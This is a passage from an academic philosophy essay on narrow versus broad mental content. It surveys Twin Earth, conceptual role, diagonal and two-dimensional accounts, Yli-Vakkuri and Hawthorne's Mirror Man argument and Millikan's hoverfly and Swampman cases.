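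Stalnaker agrees that we must distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from what the sentence "London is pretty" ordinarily expresses. But he denies that this distinction gives us narrow content, because how Pierre takes the world to be may depend on his physical and social surroundings as much as the sentence's ordinary content does.

Brian Loar's argument from introspection relies on our apparent ability to tell whether two of our thoughts have the same content. Suppose Oscar moves to Twin Earth without knowing it. His thoughts are about water at first, but over years of drinking XYZ they come to be about XYZ. Nothing seems to him to have changed. If he can recognise sameness of content by introspection, some content must have stayed the same. Burge answers that Oscar knows what he is thinking now, because his thought about his own thought takes its content from that thought, but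 that it doesn't follow that he can compare it with what he was thinking years ago. Critics of Burge reply that to know his thought is about water, Oscar would have to rule out that it is about XYZ, which he can't do.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue from conscious experience. They claim that what an experience is like determines some of its content and depends only on the subject's internal state, so this content is narrow. Horgan, Tienson and George Graham imagine that aliens build a duplicate of your brain and use a computer to feed it the same inputs as yours. They find it plausible that the duplicate would have the same experiences as you and many of the same mental contents. Other philosophers reject one or both premises. Even if the argument is sound, it might cover only perception, and it would not apply to a system that has internal states but no experiences.

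### Descriptions and roles in reasoning

Philosophers who think narrow content exists disagree about what it is. Perhaps the most obvious proposal is that it is a description. For Oscar's concept of water, this could be "the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here". Twin Oscar has the same description, but the words "around here" make it pick out H2O for Oscar and XYZ for Twin Oscar.

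The main problem, which Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer raised in 1986, is that the words of the description may have broad content too. Oscar could have a duplicate in a place where people use "liquid" for certain very fine powders, and this duplicate's description would differ in meaning from Oscar's. We could replace "liquid" with another description, but its words may need replacing as well. If broad content is as common as Burge thinks, we may never reach a description made entirely of narrow terms.

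Ned Block (1986) proposed *conceptual role* instead. A representation's conceptual role is the part it plays in reasoning and decisions, between what reaches the senses and what the thinker does. Suppose that someone has a mental symbol, @, and that three things are true of her:

- If she believes P and believes Q, she is likely to believe P @ Q.
- If she believes P @ Q, she is likely to believe P.
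- If she believes P @ Q, she is likely to believe Q.

We can then reasonably interpret @ as "and". Oscar's concept of water also has a role. If he is thirsty and believes a glass contains water, for example, he is likely to drink from it. Twin Oscar's matching concept has the same role, because the reasoning happens inside each of them.

The theory works best for logical words, but even there it faces Kripke's objection to dispositions, because people tend to make some bad inferences. Another problem is that most beliefs are connected with many others. If all these connections contribute to content, then learning something new about water changes the content of the concept of water, and we can no longer distinguish a change of belief from a change of meaning.

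Block himself raised the main objection when he asked, "is narrow content really content?" A belief's role in reasoning does not specify how the world must be for the belief to be true. Block thought this conceptual role helps determine content, but left open whether it is itself a kind of content.

### A function from environments to broad contents

Stephen White (1982) and Fodor (1987) defined narrow content by what it is supposed to do. Oscar and Twin Oscar share something that gives Oscar a belief about H2O and Twin Oscar a belief about XYZ. So let the narrow content of "water is wet" be a function *f* that takes an environment and gives a broad content:

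- *f*(Earth) = that H2O is wet
- *f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

What a concept refers to depends partly on the environment in which the thinker acquired it. If a rocket took Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O the next morning, and he would probably mistake XYZ for it. Similarly, the word "I" follows one rule, that it refers to the speaker, but it refers to different people when different people use it.

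Fodor admitted that nobody can state such a narrow content in English, because English sentences have broad contents. More seriously, the function is not true or false by itself. Suppose Lake Superior were full of XYZ, and Oscar and Twin Oscar both thought "Lake Superior is full of water". Twin Oscar's thought would be true and Oscar's false, although both men have the same function. The proposal also gives no method for finding a particular state's function. It specifies what form a narrow content would have, but not what about Oscar gives his belief this function rather than another.

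### The diagonal

We can get a truth condition from the function by asking, for each environment, whether the thought would be true if the thinker had it there. The answers make up what Stalnaker calls a *diagonal proposition*, an idea he introduced for a different purpose. The environments here are *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked, so each specifies where the thinker is as well as what the world is like.

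In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". There are three centred worlds to consider:

- In world 1, Oscar acquired his concept of water from XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ.
- In world 2, he acquired it from H2O, and the beaker contains H2O.
- In world 3, he acquired it from H2O, but the beaker contains sulphuric acid, H2SO4.

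| Where Oscar has the thought | Is it true of world 1 (XYZ in the beaker)? | Is it true of world 2 (H2O in the beaker)? | Is it true of world 3 (H2SO4 in the beaker)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | **True** | False | False |
| World 2 | False | **True** | False |
| World 3 | False | True | **False** |

Each row gives a broad content. In the first row, Oscar thinks that the beaker contains XYZ, so his thought is true only of world 1. The second and third rows are the same, because in both worlds he thinks that the beaker contains H2O. The whole table is a small part of White and Fodor's function, which gives a broad content for each environment.

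Each entry on the diagonal, in bold, uses the same world both to determine what Oscar's thought is about and to judge whether it is true. The entries are true, true, false. The diagonal is roughly the proposition that the beaker contains the same liquid that Oscar learned to call "water". Oscar can't tell from the inside which row he is in, but his internal state does seem to determine the diagonal. Unlike the function, the diagonal has a truth condition.

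To draw up the table, however, we must decide what counts as Oscar having the same thought in another world. Block and Stalnaker (1999) argue that the obvious answers all fail. Suppose that a thought is something like a sentence in the head:

- If we hold only the form of the sentence fixed, we have to include worlds where a sentence of that form means that dogs have fur. The diagonal for "water is wet" would then be true of a world with furry dogs and nothing resembling water.
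- If we hold the broad content fixed, the beaker thought is about H2O in every row. The first row becomes false, true, false, so the diagonal is false of world 1, where it should be true.
- If we hold the narrow content fixed, we get the right table, but only by using the narrow content that the table was meant to find.

White's stricter condition was that the other world contain a functional duplicate of the thinker. Block objected that two people could then share a narrow content only if they were functional duplicates, and that all of a person's narrow contents would change whenever she learned anything. Such contents could not explain why two hungry strangers behave alike.

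A diagonal is also defined only for worlds that contain the thought. "Someone is thinking" should be false in a world without thinkers, but the diagonal has no value there. And since we need the broad contents to fill in the rows, this method cannot show that narrow content is more basic than broad content.

### Scenarios taken as actual

Chalmers asks what Oscar should conclude if he accepts that his own environment is a certain way, rather than what his thought would have been about in a different environment. This avoids the question of what to hold fixed, because Oscar's thought is never moved to another environment.

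A *scenario* is a complete hypothesis about how things are that nobody could rule out by reasoning alone. We can usually represent it by a centred world. A thought *endorses* a scenario if a thinker who accepts that the scenario is actual should, after ideal reasoning, accept the thought. The narrow content of a thought is the set of scenarios it endorses, or equivalently a function from scenarios to truth values.

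In Chalmers's example, Oscar thinks "there is water in my pool". Consider three scenarios:

- The lakes and the pool contain H2O. If Oscar accepts this, he should conclude that there is water in his pool.
- The lakes and the pool contain XYZ. If he accepts that the liquid he has always called "water" is XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ and that it is in his pool.
- The lakes contain XYZ, but the pool contains H2O. He should conclude that there is no water in his pool.

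Twin Oscar and a duplicate of Oscar's brain in a vat should both reach the same three conclusions, even if the brain has never been near a pool.

The test uses the question "If the lakes contain XYZ, is water XYZ?", and the answer is yes. If Kripke and Putnam are right, the answer to "If the lakes had contained XYZ, would water have been XYZ?" is no, because water is H2O and could not have been anything else. Chalmers uses this second kind of question to define another kind of content, which is often broad. Each thought therefore has two intensions, which always give the same truth value for the actual world.

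This also handles Burge's patient, who uses "arthritis" for whatever the people around him use it for. His thought that arthritis can occur in the thigh endorses scenarios where they use the word for a disease that can occur there. His double's thought endorses the same scenarios, although only the double lives in one of them. One of Pierre's concepts picks out, roughly, the famous city he has heard called "Londres", and the other picks out the grimy city he lives in. In some scenarios these are different cities and both his beliefs are true, so he is not irrational.

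Chalmers needs a language for describing scenarios that doesn't contain words like "water", since two duplicates would understand a description containing them differently. Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer have questioned whether a suitable language is possible. Chalmers also defines his contents by ideal reasoning, which makes them too coarse for some purposes. Every mathematical truth is true in all scenarios, so a difficult theorem has the same content as "2 + 2 = 4". He accepts this and thinks a finer-grained version could do better.

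Chalmers argues that his contents are narrow because duplicates would be justified in drawing the same conclusions. That is plausible, but it assumes that a thinker's internal state determines what she should conclude. Her dispositions can't determine this by themselves, since she is disposed to make some mistakes. If standards of correctness come from history, as Millikan thinks, duplicates with different histories might not have the same standards. Chalmers starts from rational relations between thoughts, and says that explaining something like his contents in naturalistic terms is "likely to be a major project in its own right".

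### The environments a creature is prepared for

It is also unclear how Chalmers's method applies to animals, which presumably can't consider complete hypotheses about the world. Daniel Dennett's earlier method (1982) doesn't require this. It defines a creature's narrow content as the set of environments to which the creature is best suited. Oscar's ways of drinking, washing and boating would work equally well with H2O and XYZ, so his set includes environments with either liquid, but not one whose lakes are full of clear acid.

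But an environment can suit someone without being the way she believes the world to be. Someone who believes that a murderer is after her would still do better in an environment without one. Stalnaker suggests that Dennett must mean the environments she is best prepared to cope with, which would include one with a murderer if she has locked her doors. Even this does not isolate belief, since a person who trains in martial arts may be prepared for attackers she does not think exist. A baby that pulls its hand away from something hot is also suited to a world where heat damages bodies, but it need not believe that heat does so.

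The method also gives one content for the whole creature. It describes the sort of world Oscar is ready for, but not what any particular state inside him contributes. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a single internal state represents.

### Rooms 250 and 251

In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne summarise the case against narrow content from their 2018 book. In their terms, a *thought* is a particular state of a particular thinker, and a *content assignment* gives every possible thought a content. An assignment is narrow if it always gives the same content to thoughts that are qualitatively alike, both in themselves and in how they relate to the rest of the thinker's inner life. Qualitative differences do not include differences in the identity of particular things. Two thoughts can differ qualitatively because only one is the firing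 of a certain type of neuron, but not merely because they are different firings.

Narrow assignments exist, since one gives every possible thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore ask whether a narrow assignment can be useful. They suggest that, for a useful assignment, a thought's content and its circumstances should at least together determine whether the thought is true.

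The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts the simplest of their examples. Varnsen and Twin Varnsen are duplicates in the same world, and their offices look exactly alike. Both men have the thought "I am in room 250". This is true of Varnsen but false of his twin, whose office is number 251. A narrow assignment must give both thoughts the same content, *c*. If *c* is a function from worlds to truth values, it has only one value for their world *w*, and that value will be wrong for one of them. The solution is to make *c* depend on the thinker as well:

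- *c*(*w*, Varnsen) = true
- *c*(*w*, Twin Varnsen) = false

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's next character, Loop Lady, has an inner life that repeats exactly. She can have the same thought in two cycles, true in one and false in the other, so the content must depend on the time too. This is not yet a problem for Chalmers or the diagonal, because a centred world already specifies a thinker and a time.

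The threat comes from Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. He is looking at a person called Kit on his left and an exact wax copy of Kit on his right. In each half of his brain he has a thought he would express as "Kit is human". The thought on the left refers to the person and is true, while the one on the right refers to the wax figure and is false. The two thoughts are qualitatively alike and have the same world, thinker and time, so *c* gives them the same truth value.

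We could add another parameter, such as a location, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne construct further cases to defeat such additions. Making the content depend on the thought itself would work. But then a single content would do for every thought anyone could have:

*c*(*w*, thought) = true if that thought is true in *w*, and false otherwise

Oscar's belief that water is wet and Pierre's belief that London is pretty would both have this content. The assignment is narrow and gets every truth value right, but it doesn't capture how either man takes the world to be.

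Mirror Man is also a problem for the claim that narrow content explains rationality. His left-hand thought follows from itself by reasoning alone, but it doesn't follow from the right-hand thought. The two thoughts have the same narrow content, so narrow content cannot explain this difference.

### Replies to the argument

Several replies question the description of Mirror Man. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that he is in effect two agents, in which case the parameter for the thinker is enough. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, also wonders why Mirror Man should count as one agent rather than conjoined twins.

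Jerzak also replies that left and right might make a difference. He supposes that an orange and a lemon differ only in that a molecule in one is the mirror image of a molecule in the other. By Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's standard, they would be duplicates, so being a lemon would not be an internal matter. Yet nobody would conclude that being a lemon depends on the environment in any deep way. Content could be "quite narrow" in the same sense if it depended only on a thought's internal qualities and on which side of the thinker counts as left. These replies address the Mirror Man case, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other cases that do not depend on his symmetry or on his being a single agent.

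*Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none of them refutes narrow content. *Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* (2022) argues that a defender of narrow content will deny that the paired thoughts differ in truth value. This denial would block the argument at its first step, but it is hard to defend when the thinker mistakes a wax figure for a person.

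Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that the argument fails to separate indexical thoughts, which involve ideas like "I" or "that", from other thoughts. Sawyer argued in 2007 that no viable notion of narrow content exists, so the objection is not a defense of it. The objection has some force, because the rooms and Mirror Man examples both depend on what a thinker picks out from where he is. A theory might treat indexical thoughts separately and still assign narrow content to a general belief, such as the belief that all metals conduct electricity.

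Others reject the assumption that content belongs to individual thoughts. Stalnaker doubts that we can identify a belief apart from its content and then ask what its content would be elsewhere. He thinks we ascribe beliefs to a whole creature to explain and predict what it does. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne respond by imagining a brain with one thought in a red half and another in a blue half. Which thought has which content depends on whether there is a baboon within a mile. The whole brain has the same two beliefs either way, so someone who looked only at the whole would miss an obvious dependence on the environment. Jerzak replies that Stalnaker would not accept that the brain has two separate thoughts.

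In a later exchange, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that some of their objections to assigning contents to whole thinkers were not decisive, and that Mirror Man would be no threat to one version of this approach. But the approach may not help the case for narrow content overall. Byrne (2020) argues in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content* that a more traditional framework strengthens the case against narrow content. Assigning contents to whole thinkers would also, like Dennett's proposal, leave particular internal states without contents of their own.

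Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, make two more general objections. One is that a content assignment can pair a thought with something the thought doesn't represent. Defenders of narrow content claim that people really represent the contents they assign, so a trick assignment, like the one that gives every thought the same content, is irrelevant. The other objection is that a thinker's internal state includes particular experiences as well as their qualities. Mirror Man's thoughts could be about "the person that caused *this* experience", with a different experience in each case. Their contents would then differ, but would still depend only on what is inside him. Chalmers had already suggested in 2002 that a centred world might need a marked experience as well as a marked individual and time.

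Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call contents of this kind "quasi-narrow" and argue that the claim that they exist is too weak to be interesting. One of their reasons is that particular events may exist in only one possible world. If so, no two possible thoughts involve the same internal events, and any assignment of contents to thoughts counts as quasi-narrow. Bourget and Mendelovici reply that if something can exist only in a world exactly like ours, then having it as a part is not an internal matter, since it depends on every distant galaxy being as it is.

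Bourget and Mendelovici's reply about trick assignments seems right, but they underestimate the problem with admitting particular experiences. Oscar's experiences and Twin Oscar's are different particulars, so the twins' thoughts about "this experience" would have different contents. Those contents are not narrow by the duplicate test, and the twins would no longer share the content that was supposed to explain their identical behaviour. Bourget and Mendelovici say that the usual arguments for narrow content do not require duplicates to share it, but Fodor's argument does.

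Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suggest a different account of what is internal. Someone who thinks "Dave is Dave" may feel sure of it because the two uses of the name are connected in her mind, and this connection could be internal even if neither use has a narrow content. They illustrate this with four identical spheres at the corners of a square, where A touches only B, and C touches only D. Each sphere has the same internal qualities and touches exactly one other, so describing each sphere separately does not reveal that A touches B and not C.

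On this account, Pierre's reasoning would be faultless because "Londres" and "London" are not connected in his mind, and we would not need to say what narrow content each name has for him. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have reservations about the account, partly because two uses of a name can seem securely connected and still refer to different people. But if the account works, the argument from rationality supports internal relations between thoughts, not narrow contents. The account does not obviously explain why two strangers who think "I am hungry" both look for food, and their shared behavior remains the best reason to want a content that does not depend on whom or what a thought is about.

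### Degrees of narrowness

The usual definition makes narrowness all or nothing, because content is broad if even one possible duplicate lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a way to treat narrowness as a matter of degree. This approach develops from Curtis Brown's proposal to start with everything a person believes and subtract whatever at least one duplicate does not believe.

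Suppose someone is looking at an apple. If everything behind its front surface were cut away, she could be in exactly the same internal state without seeing an apple. She would still be seeing the front surface of one, so "the front surface of an apple" is a narrower description of what she sees. It is not completely narrow, because a wax apple or a hologram could put her in the same state.

Oscar's belief that water is wet has a narrower counterpart, that the colourless, odourless liquid called "water" is wet. Twin Oscar shares this second belief. To find a duplicate who lacks it, we have to imagine a stranger environment than Twin Oscar's, such as one where "liquid" means fine powder. In general, one content is narrower than another if we have to go further from the actual world to find a duplicate who lacks it. Complete narrowness would then be an ideal, like perfect flatness. It may never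 occur, but we can still compare contents by how close they come to it.

We can also define narrowness relative to a chosen range of environments. If the range leaves out Twin Earth and everything like it, even "water is wet" may count as narrow, because every duplicate of Oscar in that range believes it. This makes a claim of narrowness easier to check, but the claim may not hold outside the range, so anyone who makes it has to say what the range is.

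## Is proximal to distal as narrow is to broad, and as intension is to extension?

The distinctions between proximal and distal rules, narrow and broad content, and intension and extension have real similarities, but they mostly do not correspond. Narrow content depends only on what is inside a system, and a proximal rule concerns only what reaches the system's boundary. Broad content and distal rules both involve the world beyond it.

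### The case for a match

Suppose two male hoverflies are alike in every internal detail. One is in a meadow where a female is flying past, and the other is in a laboratory where someone has thrown a dried pea. If their retinal images are the same, they make the same turn. Both conform to the proximal rule, but only the one in the meadow can catch a female. The case is similar to that of Oscar and Twin Oscar, who are the same inside but are thinking about different liquids.

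Different proximal rules can also serve the same distal rule, just as different intensions can have the same extension. Hoverflies and houseflies use different formulas to reach females, and "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in intension but apply to the same creatures.

All three distinctions also seem to involve a function:

- An intension takes a possible world and gives an extension.
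- A narrow content, as White and Fodor define it, takes an environment and gives a broad content.
- A proximal rule takes an environment and gives a distal result, such as a caught female or a chased pea.

Millikan does not make this three-way comparison, but a footnote in her hoverfly paper lends some support to part of it. In it, she calls her proximal assertability rules (rules about when to assert a sentence) "close relatives" of what she had called "intensions" in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Her account of intensions differed mainly in putting more emphasis on how perceivers actively explore their surroundings.

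In the 1984 book, Millikan also separates a word's intension from its sense. Two people may recognise gold by different procedures, perhaps one by its colour and the other by an acid test, and still share the public sense of the word "gold".

But Millikan opposes narrow content. As Chemero recounts, in *White Queen Psychology* (1993) she attacks the view that psychology should study only what is inside the head. She thinks we can't describe an animal's behaviour without mentioning its purposes, so two physically identical creatures might behave differently and need different explanations. She adds that a person no more carries a whole cognitive system than someone with a dime in her pocket carries the US currency system.

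In the lecture *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, Millikan also criticises the idea that a "narrow meaning" is a function from a thinker's surroundings to what a thought refers to. Any sound would refer to something in some possible context, such as a community that used it as a name, but it doesn't follow that every sound has a meaning. Similarly, a mental state might refer to something in another environment and still have no meaning in this one.

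Defenders of narrow content could reply that a thought's role in reasoning limits which functions count. But that reply relies on the role, and Block left open whether a role is a kind of content.

According to *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford 2013), one critic, David Braddon-Mitchell, would like to bring Millikan closer to two-dimensionalism, the family of theories that includes Chalmers's two intensions. Another, Jesse Prinz, wants to break down the division between internalism and externalism altogether. Millikan's rejection of narrow content therefore doesn't settle whether the distinctions match.

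### Swampman

A hoverfly's internal makeup mostly determines whether it *conforms* to the proximal rule on a given occasion, but on Millikan's account, whether it *has* the rule depends on its ancestors. To separate the two, we need to compare duplicates with different pasts.

Davidson described such a case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house, appears to recognise his friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson denied that Swampman recognises anyone, since it has never met anyone before, and he did not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

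Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and reached the same verdict for a different reason. Davidson was concerned with the double's lack of a personal past and thought it could acquire thoughts in time, while Millikan was more concerned with its lack of ancestors. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that without ancestors none of Swampman's organs has a purpose, so thinking is no more the purpose of its brain than making good soup for cannibals is.

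Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates the point with a man who has a heart attack just as a swamp duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, because the pump in the duplicate's chest isn't supposed to do anything.

We can extend this argument to proximal rules, although Millikan and Lalor do not do so here. Suppose that a male hoverfly has a blind spot for certain image speeds, as in Millikan's quoverfly example, and that lightning creates an exact duplicate of him, a swamp fly. An image moves across each fly's retina at one of those speeds, and neither fly moves. The real fly has failed to turn by the formula that brought his ancestors to females, while the swamp fly has not failed at anything. At other speeds both flies turn by the formula, but only the real one is following a rule. Since the two flies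 have the same internal dispositions and only one has the proximal rule, the rule is not narrow.

If Davidson had narrow content, Swampman has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is trivial, because narrow content is defined as whatever content physical duplicates share. So if Millikan is right about rules, Swampman shares all of Davidson's narrow content but none of his proximal rules.

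Duplicates can differ even in some of their dispositions. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) gives the example of a knight who is not vulnerable in his armour, although an exact duplicate of his body would be vulnerable without it. Millikan uses "narrow" only for dispositions that we can describe without mentioning anything beyond the body, such as a disposition to move in a certain way after a certain stimulation. These are the dispositions the two flies share.

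### Could rules do without history?

Many philosophers think Swampman would obviously have thoughts. If they are right, perhaps standards of correctness do not depend on history, and a proximal rule could be narrow after all.

Consciousness makes the objection harder to dismiss. Many philosophers think that what people experience depends only on their present physical state. In that case, Swampman would have a sensation of red whenever Davidson would have had one. It would seem to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dretske denied that experience depends only on one's present physical state, while Neander and Papineau deny that an experience requires a state with content.

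Millikan replies by asking what psychology can generalise about. Members of a species are alike because they inherit copies of the same genes and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations, so a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one. Swampman is like Davidson because the two have the same inner structure. By examining Swampman, we could learn that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which we couldn't learn by examining another human. Davidson therefore belongs to one kind with other humans and to another with Swampman, but Millikan argues that no kind suitable for science includes both Swampman and humans in general, and so human psychology does not apply to Swampman.

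This argument seems to prove less than Millikan needs. A doctor treating Swampman's infected foot would do well to rely on her knowledge of human feet. Millikan accepts that we can infer Swampman's reflexes from human ones, but only because we know that he is a copy of a human being. Even if she is right that this is no basis for a science, it shows only that Swampman is not human, and leaves open whether a state needs a history to represent something.

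Papineau once answered differently, allowing that Swampman might have thoughts but considering this irrelevant to teleosemantics, which is about what representation is in the actual world. Schulte objected that reducing representation to selected purposes rules out even the possibility of representation without selection. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, responds that a history of selection is part of the nature of representation. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the Swampman objection can be made without a fictitious creature, so dismissing Swampman as unreal is not enough.

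Lalor takes a middle position. He imagines that a duplicate of himself appears just as he is about to wave away a fly, and both start to move their hands. Lalor thinks that if there is a fly near the duplicate too, and the duplicate's eyes follow it as he waves, the duplicate's states are by then about that fly. But if a miracle moved the duplicate to a new planet at every instant, each with its own fly-like insects, his states would have no content, because nothing would tie him to any one environment. Lalor therefore still thinks that content requires a past, but only a few seconds of it.

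Other philosophers try to explain purposes without history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the purpose of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. His proposal would not make the hoverfly's proximal rule narrow either. A duplicate in a world without female hoverflies would gain nothing by turning according to the formula, so the same mechanism would not have that purpose there.

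Timothy Schroeder's theory is more promising for anyone who wants a narrow rule. On his view, a part's purpose is what a feedback system regulates it to do, and that system could be entirely inside an animal. A state represents a condition if its purpose is to correspond to that condition, so the system that produces the state must be disposed to correct mismatches. Hundertmark objects that a healthy visual system can't correct its mistakes in complete darkness. Either its states lose their content in the dark, or what counts is what the system would do in standard conditions. Hundertmark argues that past selection is the most plausible source of those conditions, which would make the theory depend on history.

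### What the hoverfly chases and what he should catch

Both flies in the opening example are real hoverflies, so they don't differ in the relevant history. We can still ask whether a fly's internal dispositions and surroundings together determine his distal rule, as White and Fodor's function assigns a broad content to each environment. The table below is not from Millikan, but it uses her version of the hoverfly, with females that usually cruise at 8 m/s.

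| What passes the fly | What he chases | What happens | What he is supposed to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A female flying straight at him at 8 m/s | The female | They meet | A female |
| A female flying straight at him at 4 m/s | The female | He misses her | A female |
| A distant bird | The bird | He never reaches it | A female |
| A pea thrown at a female's usual speed | The pea | He intercepts it | A female |

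We can work out the second and third columns from the fly's dispositions and what passes him, but not the last column. It stays the same in every row, including those with no female.

This is very different from Twin Earth. Twin Oscar grew up with XYZ, so his word "water" applies to XYZ, and he uses it correctly. On Millikan's account, a hoverfly that spent its whole life among flying peas would never do what it is supposed to do. If distal rules worked like Twin Oscar's word, the fly would have a rule for catching peas and would be following it well.

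We could try to repair the analogy by using the environment of the fly's ancestors. Imagine a species whose males have the same turning mechanism, but whose ancestors used it to intercept floating seeds, which they ate. A male of this species could be an exact duplicate of a hoverfly, but his distal rule would be to catch seeds. A disposition and a history together yield a distal rule, but we need the same history to turn the disposition into a proximal rule. In the repaired analogy, the disposition therefore corresponds to narrow content, and both rules are among the results of combining it with a history.

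In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan argues for a similar conclusion about thoughts. Suppose someone proposes that Swampman's thoughts refer to whatever his dispositions connect them with in his surroundings. She calls dispositions that involve the surroundings "wide", and argues that they place no limits on reference unless we bring in history:

- Swampman's actual encounters are an unreliable guide. He may take his wife's sister for his wife in the garden and never find out. He may also never again learn or do anything connected with some of his thoughts, such as one about molybdenum.
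- If every possible encounter counts, his thought about his wife will be connected with every possible lookalike.
- If only encounters with things that really exist count, what he is thinking of may depend on whether his wife has a double in Australia, since he could have met her.

Millikan also asks what principle would allow Swampman glasses but not an electron microscope, or would exclude a visit to a park full of mechanical rabbits. Considering only normal conditions doesn't help. A magicians' convention has ordinary air and light, so its conditions are normal for human beings, but they may still be bad for recognising a rabbit. Millikan thinks we can explain why only by looking at how people acquired that ability.

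She admits that putting the burden of proof on her opponents is not the best way to argue, and that a better principle might exist. The hoverfly example makes her conclusion more convincing because the problem it raises does not depend on which encounters we count. Even with a complete list of everything the fly would chase, we could not tell what it is supposed to catch.

### Intensions that do not determine extensions

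In the standard sense, an intension and a world together determine an extension, with no room for error. Millikan's intensions are closer to procedures for deciding when to use a word, and someone can carry out such a procedure perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

Suppose that a prospector recognises gold by looking for shiny yellow lumps. (The example is not Millikan's.) For any world *w*:

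- gold(*w*) = the set of things made of gold in *w*
- test(*w*) = the set of things that pass the prospector's test in *w*

If some of the shiny yellow lumps in *w* are iron pyrite, then test(*w*) includes them but gold(*w*) does not. When the prospector calls one of them "gold", he follows his procedure correctly but says something false. Millikan accepts that proximal assertability rules likewise do not determine a sentence's truth conditions.

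If anything, standard intensions belong on the distal side. The standard intension of a sentence represents its truth condition, and Millikan's distal truth rules also concern truth conditions. Two people who follow the same truth rule for "It is snowing in Atlanta" therefore give the sentence the same standard intension, even if one looks out of a window and the other reads a weather report. They differ in what Millikan calls intensions.

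The two distinctions also differ in the direction of explanation. A standard intension determines an extension, whereas in Millikan's theory, people keep a procedure for recognising gold because it has usually led them to gold. Different procedures agree because people keep them for the same purpose. By contrast, the intensions of "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" don't explain why the two terms apply to the same animals.

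It is also doubtful that Millikan's intensions are a kind of content. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss a man, Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. Followers of Frege would say that Fred's two beliefs present the same man in different ways, and that these *modes of presentation* are part of what Fred believes.

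Mann and Pain explain that Millikan's theory does not use modes of presentation. Fred has two *unicepts*, Millikan's term for mental structures that stand in for things and help a thinker identify them again. One unicept responds to the name "Twain" and to phrases like "the author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*". The other responds to the name "Clemens" and to the sight of the man in the street. Fred's two beliefs have the same content, but they affect him differently because they use different unicepts.

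If this explanation works, people can recognise the same thing by different signs without their thoughts differing in content. Not all supporters of teleosemantics agree. Mann and Pain note that Neander wants her theory to include the finer distinctions that followers of Frege make.

### Different rules for the same cases

Two conditions can also be equally distal and differ only in intension. "Human" and "featherless biped" are an old example of terms that apply to the same creatures. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) describes a view on which such terms differ in meaning if people use different properties to decide when to apply them. Both terms are about creatures in the world, so they are equally distal even if they differ in meaning.

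In a similar example, Fodor supposes, unrealistically, that all the flies around a frog are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. Being a fly and being a small, dark, moving thing are then distal conditions with the same extension in the frog's surroundings. But if the frog snapped at a pellet, it would be making a mistake if its internal state represents flies, and not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

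Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whom Mann and Pain criticise, think that natural selection can't distinguish between descriptions that pick out the same things. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, and flies were the only small, dark, moving things around, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them survive too. Distal rules would then have extensions but no definite intensions.

Millikan's example of the red, fur-lined coat suggests a reply. Even if all and only the red coats in a town had fur linings, the fur would keep people warm, not the colour. So when two properties always occur together, one can explain an effect that the other doesn't. The question of which property of flies explains the frog's success can therefore have an answer, though the example doesn't settle what it is.

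Two proximal rules can also differ in intension but not in extension. Suppose that no image ever moves across a hoverfly's retina at between 500° and 510° per second. The hoverfly rule and the quoverfly rule then agree about every image that ever occurs, and disagree only about images that could have occurred but didn't. Both rules are only about what happens on the retina. The distinction between intension and extension therefore applies at any distance from the animal, so it can't be the same as the distinction between proximal and distal.

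### Distance and sharing

A content can be near or far, and duplicates may or may not share it. These are separate questions, and each combination of answers seems possible. The following examples assume, for the sake of argument, that there is such a thing as narrow content:

| | Every duplicate shares it (narrow) | Some duplicate lacks it (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximal** | An image is moving across my retina. | An image is moving across this very retina. |
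| **Distal** | The watery stuff around here is wet. | H2O is wet. |

The top-right and bottom-left cells are exceptions to the pairing of proximal with narrow and distal with broad. The pairing is tempting because the top-left and bottom-right cells look like typical cases.

The content about "this very retina" is proximal but not narrow, because a duplicate's matching thought is about his own retina. Similarly, each person's assertability rules concern her own nerve endings. Millikan adds that if she tried to match her sentences to what was happening at somebody else's nerve endings, she would be following a distal rule, so the same retinal event is proximal for one person and distal for another.

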